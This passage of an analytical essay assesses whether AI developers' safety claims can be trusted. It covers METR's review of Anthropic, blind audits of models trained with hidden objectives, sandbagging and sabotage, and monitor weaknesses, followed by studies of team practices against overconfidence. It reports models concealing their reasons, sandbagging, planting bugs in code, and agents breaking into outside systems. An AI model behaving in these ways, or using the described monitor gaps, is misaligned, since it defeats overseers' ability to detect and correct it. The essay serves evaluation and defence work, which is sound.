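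Interviews could show whether staff agree with the company's official answers, but only if enough people are interviewed. In 2025 METR asked to question employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written on the checklist. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before publication, whose account was consistent with the checklist. If one in five of the relevant staff had known of a problem, and staff were willing to speak, a single interview with a randomly chosen person would have had an 80% chance of missing it. With fifteen such interviews, the chance would have fallen to about 4%.

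METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it depends on the company in other ways. Partway through the November study, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR had no means of insisting on it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

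Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the study at all. He wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version and for whatever else its leaders know. A subpoena would remove the company's control over who sees the evidence, but it would work best for documents that already exist. In 2025 Anthropic had no document showing that its answer about training pressure was wrong, or at least the people who wrote the answer did not know of one. They had to investigate to find out, and a company that expects its answers to be used in a congressional hearing may be less willing to do that.

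## Testing the auditors with planted flaws

METR could point out gaps in Anthropic's arguments, but it had no reliable figure for how often the company's tests would miss a dangerous model. Collman and colleagues want every developer to publish that figure. One way to estimate it is to run a blind audit, in which auditors search a model for a planted flaw without being told what it is. If auditors rarely find planted flaws, finding nothing in a new model is not very reassuring.

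### One hidden objective, four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind, run by Samuel Marks and his colleagues. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that a reward model might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents saying that reward models make these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

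The model also exploited the other five. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the belief that reward models rate them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of earning high ratings. It readily admitted this when asked, so the researchers also trained it to conceal its reasons.

Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed. On the best team,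 one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes.

Success depended on access to the training data. Only a very small part of the data discussed reward models' mistakes, but a team that found that part could read the full list of mistakes there or ask the model for it. Anthropic later showed that a simple search of the data for text about unintended AI behaviour would have found the same documents. If a flaw arises by accident, the training data may contain no such documents. Unlike auditors of a new model, the teams also knew that the model was flawed and saw an example of what it did.

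Marks told VentureBeat that researchers could currently "probably catch it in all the cases where this happens", but warned that this might change. He may have been thinking of the three auditing teams with full access, all of which found the flaw, but their success with one flaw is weak evidence for a claim about all cases.

### Larger sets of flaws

People can't repeat an exercise like this once they know the answer, and there are few experts to recruit. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, got around both problems by building AI auditors, which can start afresh any number of times. One of these auditors succeeded in 13% of attempts on the same hidden objective, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, though this may overstate the auditor's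 ability, because the researchers had developed it on the same exercise they used to test it. Another auditor, which held hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, although a person had to review the conversations it picked out.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted a wider range of flaws. They trained copies of an open model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right.

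The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of attempts with the best tool. Its success rate averaged 22% across all the tools on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. A developer that tested its auditors only on the easier models would greatly overestimate their ability to find flaws.

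Extra information sometimes made the auditor worse. When the researchers gave it summaries written by another automated auditor, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The auditor asked the model far fewer questions of its own, and many of them followed up suspicions from the summaries. It became better at noticing models that deferred too much to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but worse at noticing those that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). This is a reason to let auditors examine a model before they read anyone else's findings.

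### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, so the scores don't show how often the auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. Two other exercises included both flawed and sound models, with very different results.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One group prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours and judged only one of the five models correctly. They thought each of the sound models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. They also wrote that they were confident that only one model, which was in fact a sandbagger,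 should be deployed.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which can bring out hidden abilities. Nobody had told them how they had done so far. They caught the sandbagger they had previously cleared and cleared one of the sound models, but they also became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which they had been right to suspect.

The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The auditors' overall probabilities for the five models give a score of about 0.63 before they could train the models and 0.45 afterwards. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A great deal of skilled work had made the auditors more confident but not more accurate, though Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their stated probabilities,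 and they warn that the exercise was too small to give a detection rate.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They used three models that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that they had not trained to do so. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

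| Exercise | Did the researchers try to hide the flaw? | Flawed models caught | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without training the models | Yes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | Yes | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | No | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The difference probably has more to do with the flaws than with the auditors' skill. Taylor's colleagues had set out to fool the auditors, while nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its "hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic.

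Bowman's part was also essential, because the automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but the auditor lost that evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. Thiokol's analysis of the O-rings lost its warning about temperature in a similar way.

### What 3 out of 4 can show

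*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports four exercises in which the company tested parts of its real audit process on deliberately misaligned models. The most recent audit missed the flaw, and the three earlier ones succeeded. The count is approximate, because a footnote on the earlier successes describes four studies instead of three, and one of them is the search that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

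If auditors catch 3 of 4 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%, assuming the flaws are independent and equally hard to find. If the true rate were only 19.4%, the auditors would still catch at least three flaws 2.5% of the time. If it were 99.4%, they would catch three or fewer 2.5% of the time.

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model has a flaw after an audit finds nothing:

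chance of a flaw after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here *p* is the chance of a flaw before the audit, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate at which auditors wrongly flag sound models. With no false alarms, the results are:

| Detection rate | Starting from a 10% chance of a flaw | Starting from a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (low end of the interval) | 8.2% | 45% |
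| 75% (3 of 4 taken at face value) | 2.7% | 20% |
| 99.4% (high end) | 0.07% | 0.6% |

The same record is thus compatible with an audit that is almost uninformative and with one that nearly settles the question. A developer that needs a single figure can average over the uncertainty. If every detection rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible before the exercise, catching 3 of 4 planted flaws makes the expected rate two-thirds, and a clean audit then lowers a 10% chance of a flaw to about 3.6%. That reduction is useful, but it does not support a claim that the risk is below 1%.

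False alarms weaken the evidence further. If auditors catch 75% of flawed models but also flag a third of sound ones, a clean audit lowers the 10% chance of a flaw only to 4%. A flag raises it only to 20%, so managers would soon learn that most flags are false alarms.

More planted flaws would narrow the interval. Auditors would have to catch 29 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they find at least 90% of such flaws. If they actually find 75%, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 70 flaws. If every planted behaviour or model in Anthropic's exercises is counted separately, auditors caught about 15 out of 19, which gives an interval from 54% to 94%. But several of those flaws closely resembled one another, and only one of the exercises used a flaw that researchers had worked extensively to make hard to find.

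A monitor can also do well on average and still miss one kind of attack. In April, Anthropic reported tests of the system that monitors how its staff use Claude. The current monitor flagged every transcript in a set of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR tester had devised. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the model would reliably exploit such weaknesses on its own. To test the next stage, which decides what researchers see, Anthropic also mixed five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's real traffic. That stage picked out four. This kind of test is particularly useful because the system has to find the planted cases among everything else that happened that day.

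### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

These calculations assume that planted flaws are representative of accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a team trying to fool auditors may create a flaw that is harder to detect than an accidental one.

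Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models from a published set of "model organisms", the field's name for models with planted flaws. On average, the models scored 86% as well as the original model in conversation and 47% as well on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. No developer would release a model in that state, so success in auditing one may be weak evidence about audits of real products.

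The damage seems to make some audits easier and others harder. In another set of 19 models, Wang and colleagues used a tool that reads a model's half-formed predictions from its internal activity. The tool revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The internal activity of other models contained obvious traces of their training, which would help an auditor who looked there. A detection rate measured on damaged models could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the auditor's tools.

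Wang and colleagues respond by proposing better planted flaws. They would check that a model really has the flaw, that it has kept its general abilities, and that its reasoning and internal activity look normal. They also blend the flawed model with the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × flawed weights

At *q* = 1 the model keeps the whole flaw and all the damage, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. Researchers look for a value in between that leaves the flaw strong enough to study. Wang and colleagues tried this on flaws that a medical model might pick up from its training data, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. The blended models kept more of their abilities and behaved more naturally.

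This answers the objection about damage, but someone still has to think of each flaw before planting it. If auditors find the planted flaws, that is only weak evidence that they would find flaws nobody has imagined. Their failures are more informative, because missing even an artificial flaw reveals a real gap in the audit.

In the flaw that Anthropic's audit missed, the model put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions using the same memory file. Anthropic pointed out that its monitoring did catch this behaviour and that its staff were not using models in a way that would trigger it. That was a fair answer about this flaw, but the result also showed that an audit could overlook serious behaviour that appears only in situations it doesn't cover. For much the same reason, Anthropic's audits gave no warning of the hacking-test incidents it disclosed that July.

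Incidents like these can supply natural flaws for later tests. A developer could keep the flawed model, mix it with sound ones and give them all to auditors who haven't heard about the incident. Automated auditors would be especially suitable, provided their training data doesn't include reports of it. These tests would leave out flaws that nobody has noticed, but they would show whether auditors have become better at finding the kind that arise naturally in training.

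### Why outsiders should set the test

Auditors are often close colleagues of the people who plant the flaws. In the saboteur exercise, Bowman was both the auditor and a co-author. He did not know which models were flawed, but his colleagues decided how hard the task would be.

Research on image classifiers, AI systems that identify what a picture shows, suggests how much independent testing can matter. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier misread it, and many researchers have published defences that seemed to work in their own tests. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested ten methods of detecting altered pictures and defeated them all. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they fully overcame six of nine defences accepted at a leading conference and partly overcame a seventh. In guidelines published in 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues told researchers to define exactly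 what an attacker can do, test against attackers who know how the defence works, and release their code. Other researchers set up a public ranking of defences based on standard tests. Yet in 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues re-tested 13 more defences and overcame them all, although the original researchers had tried to test against attackers who adapt. Defences have improved since then, but in 2024 the best classifiers still misread about a quarter of altered pictures on a standard benchmark. Chatbots have the same problem. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models and got past most of them in over 90% of attempts, though most of the original authors had reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

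Guidelines alone did not make authors good judges of their own defences, probably because people who could think of a successful attack would already have fixed the weakness. Auditors who choose their own planted flaws face a similar difficulty. To avoid this, an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could plant flaws in copies of a developer's model, mix them with sound copies, and publish how many flawed copies the developer's auditors caught and how many sound ones they flagged. The developer would have to share its model and some of its training methods.

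## Trials of team practices against overconfidence

Planted flaws show how well auditors search, but a team still has to decide how confident to be about its own system. Researchers have tested several practices that might help. Some lower people's confidence in all their claims, while others help people tell their true claims from their false ones, which forecasting researchers call resolution.

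Suppose a team makes ten safety claims, of which eight are true, and is 95% sure of each. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.18. Lowering its confidence in every claim to 80% improves the score only to 0.16, and lowering it to 60% worsens the score to 0.20. But if the team gives the true claims 90% and the false ones 40%, it scores 0.04. A practice that only lowers confidence across the board can therefore improve or worsen the score slightly, while large improvements come from recognizing which claims are more doubtful.

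### Asking why one might be wrong

Considering the opposite means asking, before settling on a judgement, how things would look if the opposite were true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this strategy in two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. The strategy corrected bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Similarly, listing the weaknesses of their own case worked for Babcock's negotiators, but warnings about bias did not.

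Lord and colleagues had only 150 participants across both experiments. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later tested a version of the strategy on experts in a realistic setting. They studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen, and found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. A safety team faces the same bias whenever it starts from the previous model's risk grade.

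These experiments measured how much an earlier opinion or an arbitrary number distorted people's judgement. They did not show that the final answers were correct. But the practice takes minutes, so a team needs little evidence to justify trying it. For each reassuring result, the team could ask whether it would have trusted the same test if the model had failed.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The main trial is a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, which Collins summarises in *The premortem*. They had 178 university students each use one of five methods to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, their confidence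 rose again, and it rose most in the premortem group.

Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the less confident students were more accurate. If the plan was good, the premortem may have made them too pessimistic. The rebound also matters for safety teams, because it shows that an untested solution can restore confidence. A team that thinks of a way past its filter, and then of a fix, should keep its lower confidence estimate until someone has tested the fix.

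### Training and scoring forecasters

The best evidence that people can learn to make more accurate estimates comes from the Good Judgment Project, a group of researchers who competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The group recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group randomly assigned volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in online teams.

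The most effective training taught people to begin with how often similar events had happened in the past, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that trained forecasters had better (lower) Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 6% to 12%. In the second year, the average score was 0.34 with training and 0.39 without. (The project used an older version of the scale, on which someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.) The comparison left out people who had attempted 30 questions or fewer, which weakens the random assignment a little, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in every year.

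Training improved both calibration and resolution, though the statistical evidence was clearer for resolution. Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 of the project's forecasts in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved this overconfidence over the following year, and in trained teams it fell to 1 point.

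Forecasters did worst when they claimed certainty. Mellers and colleagues found that events called 100% certain early in the forecasting period happened only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those called certain near the end. Many people were slow to revise an early forecast. The most accurate forecasters, the top 2% from the first year, revised far more often, making nearly eight predictions per question in the second year while others made fewer than two.

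Three features of the tournaments limit how far the results apply to safety claims. Most questions had a clear answer within months, so forecasters learned how accurate they were, whereas a claim about catastrophe may never get a useful answer. The team members were volunteers who communicated only through a website. They had no manager who wanted a particular answer and no product to release.

The third limitation concerns rare events. One question in 2011 asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which was reasonable given how often such clashes had happened, and lowered it as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained individuals (1.44 against 1.31),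 about what they would have got by answering 15% and 19% throughout. One question isn't enough to show that training backfires, since anyone who rightly calls an event unlikely scores badly when it happens. But past frequencies are a poor guide when conditions are changing, which may partly explain why superforecasters did so badly on the AI forecasts that Todd reviewed.

### Can a course cure confirmation bias?

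In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether debiasing training would change a decision modelled on the Challenger launch. They asked 290 business students whether to keep a car in a race despite the risk of engine failure. As with the shuttle's O-rings, the danger became clear only to students who compared the temperatures at races with and without engine failures. Some students had already played a video game that taught them about confirmation bias and gave them feedback on their mistakes. About 59% of these students chose to race, compared with 72% of those who had not yet played it.

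The students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, the gap remained when the researchers compared only students who trained within a few days of the exercise. Trained students were also less confident in their choice, whichever option they picked, but most of them still made the same mistake as the managers who launched Challenger.

A similar exercise seems to help professionals. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran a 40-minute session built around the same racing case for 118 students and 71 people who assess risks for a European government. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards. But the researchers compared each person's answers before and after the session, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice.

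*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) pooled 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Scimex's *Change my mind* reports that overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce, and that practice with feedback worked better than explaining what a bias is. However, members of the research team wrote in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that "confirmation bias won't budge". A developer could reasonably train its staff to estimate probabilities, but it should not rely on a course to make them look for evidence against their own claims. Making that search a compulsory step in the work would be safer.

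### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

One way to make the search compulsory is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whether or not they disagree with it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this role with sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from other group members but were all written by the researchers. In some groups, everyone favoured a low sum. In others, one member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter, using the same arguments in both cases.

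Participants who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, while sincere dissent made their thinking more varied. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. Sincere dissent again did better than a devil's advocate, even one known to hold the opinion they argued for. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter helps even when wrong, because the majority's power comes from being unanimous.

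More varied thinking does not always lead to better decisions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured the decisions themselves. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could find the right answer only by combining it. Dissent improved the groups' decisions. OpenAI faced a problem of this kind in July 2026, when the leaders handling the outage did not know what two other groups had learned about the agents' message board. Dissent in the leaders' meeting would have helped only if someone from those groups had been there.

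Sincere dissent is also not enough if the dissenters have no power. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger the night before the launch, and four managers overruled them. An assigned critic may be more useful in AI safety than in the discussions Nemeth studied, because the critic can often produce evidence as well as arguments. A prompt that gets past a filter is equally convincing whether the person who wrote it doubted the filter or was only assigned to test it.

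### Fixing the analysis before seeing the result

Scientists, like safety teams, have trouble judging results they hope for, and scientists in some fields now decide how to judge a result before anyone knows what it is. For a registered report, a journal reviews a study's question and methods and commits to publishing the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

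Scheel and her colleagues did not assign the formats at random, and researchers may choose a registered report when they want to test an idea they doubt. But even if that explained half the gap, the ordinary papers would still have confirmed their hypotheses about 26 percentage points too often. Readers learn very little from a "yes" when the process almost always ends in one. Readers of safety evaluations have the same difficulty if they see only tests that ended in a decision to release.

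Physicists often go further and hide the answer from themselves. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement "performed without looking at the answer". A computer might add a secret number to the result so that the physicists can check their equipment and calculations without knowing whether the result agrees with earlier ones. They remove the number only when they have finished checking. If they saw the true result sooner, they might stop looking for errors as soon as it matched their expectations. Stanford News (2015) reports that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter have urged other fields to adopt the method.

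The evidence for blind analysis is mostly indirect. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, say only that there is "at least circumstantial evidence" that expectations biased past measurements. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned physics teams to work blind and checked whether they were right more often. The argument for blind analysis is still strong, because people can't steer their work towards a particular answer while the result is hidden from them.

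A safety team could work blind by having a computer hide which results came from the new model and which from an older one. The team would fix bugs in the grading and decide which runs to exclude before learning which was which. This would keep the team from checking only the alarming results for errors. Blinding would not help if the test itself could not detect the danger. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, for example, would have missed GPT-4o's flattery even if they had been run blind.

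### Speaking up and reporting near misses

A team that weighs its evidence well can still be wrong if someone has withheld bad news. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, uses the term "psychological safety" for an atmosphere in which people can admit a mistake or raise a problem without fear of humiliation or punishment. Her paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors, but she found more. Her explanation is that staff in those units were more willing to report errors, so the hospital detected a larger share of them.

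According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff, while a nurse in a punitive unit said she had been "made to feel like a two-year-old" after making an error. Units in the same hospital could be at opposite extremes, so a company with a good overall reputation might still have a team where people keep quiet.

Eight units are too few to prove Edmondson's explanation, and she did not assign managers to them at random. Her finding still shows why a count of reported errors is hard to interpret. Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 20% of them, while another makes 60 and reports 50%. The second appears worse, with 30 reports against 20, although it makes fewer errors. For the same reason, a developer that discloses more incidents than its rivals may just be looking for them more carefully.

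Aviation has the best-known system for collecting bad news from people who might otherwise hide it. National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* traces it to a crash in which an airliner hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines. After the crash, the US aviation regulator (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system with NASA and gave immunity to staff who used it.

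The system has run since 1976 and has collected more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Many airlines also run their own programmes, which respond to reports with corrective action instead of punishment. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these at 262 operators.

These figures show that people use the systems, not that the systems prevent crashes. The National Academies report *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) calls fatal accident rates the most important measure of aviation safety, but the effect of reporting on those rates is very hard to isolate. Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems improved over the same period. Fatal accidents are also too rare for an effect to show up quickly. Suppose reporting cuts the risk of a fatal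 accident by a third, from 1 in 3 million flights to 1 in 4.5 million. A country with 10 million flights a year would need about 35 years of records from before reporting began and 35 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*Motivations for Incident Reporting* also points out that many reports only remind operators of hazards they already understand, and that the money spent on reporting might do more good elsewhere. Still, the case for sharing near misses is strong where one organisation's warning could prevent another's accident, as it might have at the mountain.

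AI developers had a similar opportunity in 2026. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A shared report might have led OpenAI to check its own sandboxes sooner, but nobody at Anthropic had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them when it searched after OpenAI's disclosure. This is only one case, but it is fairly direct evidence that news of a failure at one developer can lead another to find its own.

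### How strong the evidence is

| Practice | Best kind of evidence | Effect on stated confidence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Laboratory experiments | Often lowers it | Less bias, but few checks against the truth |
| Premortem | An experiment with students | Lowers it, but it rebounds | Not shown |
| Forecasting training | Randomized trials in four tournaments | Lowers it slightly | 6% to 12% better scores |
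| Assigned devil's advocate | Laboratory experiments | May strengthen existing views | Not shown |
| Sincere dissent | Laboratory experiments | Little evidence | Better decisions on some group problems |
| Registered reports | Comparison of published papers | Far fewer positive findings | Probably better, but not measured directly |
| Blind analysis | Case reports from physics | Little evidence | Not shown by a trial |
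| Psychological safety | Comparison of eight hospital units | Not measured | More errors detected |
| Near-miss reporting | Decades of use without a control group | Not measured | Effect on accidents unknown |

A practice with a weak grade may still work. Forecasting training has strong evidence partly because its questions are easy to score, while premortems and blind analysis are for harder problems in which researchers rarely learn the right answer.

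### A claim of 99%, worked through

Several of these practices are easy to combine. For example, a team about to claim that a new filter stops at least 99% of harmful requests could first make the claim precise enough to test. It could specify that outside testers who know how the filter works will write 1,000 new harmful requests, and that people who did not build the filter will judge whether each one got through.

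Next, the team writes down what it will say after each possible result:

| Requests that get through | What the team will say |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The filter stops at least 99% |
| 5 to 15 | The test did not settle the claim, and this is the measured rate |
| 16 or more | The filter stops less than 99% |

A filter that stops exactly 99% has less than a 5% chance of landing in the top row and less than a 5% chance of landing in the bottom row. A filter that stops 99.8% would reach the top row about 95% of the time. Without a rule, a team that saw seven failures might have declared success because 99.3% was above its target.

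Before the test, the five members each privately write down how likely the top row is. Four put it between 85% and 95%, but the fifth, who handles requests in languages other than English, puts it at 40%. Her estimate is more useful than the 80% average because it identifies a sincere dissenter. The team asks her to explain her doubts before anyone else speaks.

The team then holds a premortem, in which members suggest that the filter failed because attackers spread a request over several messages, wrote in a language the filter had rarely encountered, or found a platform where the filter was switched off. The testers add requests of the first two kinds to their test set. The third possibility requires a separate check on every platform. A check like this would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors.

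The team also sets a date for scoring the forecasts. Suppose seven requests get through. The team reports that the filter stopped 99.3% of the test requests, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.6% to 99.7%. It does not claim 99%, because the interval extends below that. On the Brier scale used at the start, a member who gave the top row 90% scores 0.81 and the dissenter scores 0.16. She may have been lucky, so the team keeps the scores private and looks for a pattern over twenty or more claims. It also schedules a second test with new requests in three months, since attackers will keep learning.

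Apart from the testing, the exercise might take a few hours of the team's time. Its main weakness is that the team and the testers still choose what counts as a harmful request. If they all overlook the same kind of attack, every forecast could be badly wrong about actual use even if it is well calibrated for the test.

### What AI developers report using

The developers' documents describe partial versions of several of these practices. The Anthropic employees who stress-tested the pilot sabotage report had an assigned role but were free to reach their own conclusion, so they were more like independent reviewers than devil's advocates. OpenAI's promise to let testers' concerns block a launch would give sincere dissenters some power.

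Both companies set capability thresholds before testing a model. This partly resembles a registered report, but the company can still choose how to interpret a borderline result and how much to publish. Anthropic's blind audits resemble blind analysis in some ways.

Scored forecasts are harder to find. Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for informal forecasts of how much a model's test results might improve before the next round of testing, but did not require anyone to score them. Nobody could have properly scored most answers to Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, because "unlikely" covered every probability below 50%.

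In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, also from 2025, lets employees raise concerns about breaches. These channels are mainly for reporting broken rules, whereas aviation's system also collects oddities and close calls. An agent that leaves a note for another agent may not break any company policy, so an employee who noticed this in May 2026 might not have thought to report it through such a channel. OpenAI's later rule for pausing suspicious runs covers more of these cases, but only once a monitor has raised a severe alert.

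No AI developer appears to have published a trial of any of these practices on its own staff. A company could run one by randomly choosing which safety claims go through a premortem or a blind analysis, then having outsiders check all the claims in the same way. Such a trial would need many claims. The Good Judgment Project detected improvements of about a tenth by comparing groups of roughly 100 to 200 people who each made dozens of forecasts. A safety team of 20 could not produce that much data in a year, so developers would probably have to pool their results. Pooling would also make it harder for any one developer to leave out the claims that turned out badly.
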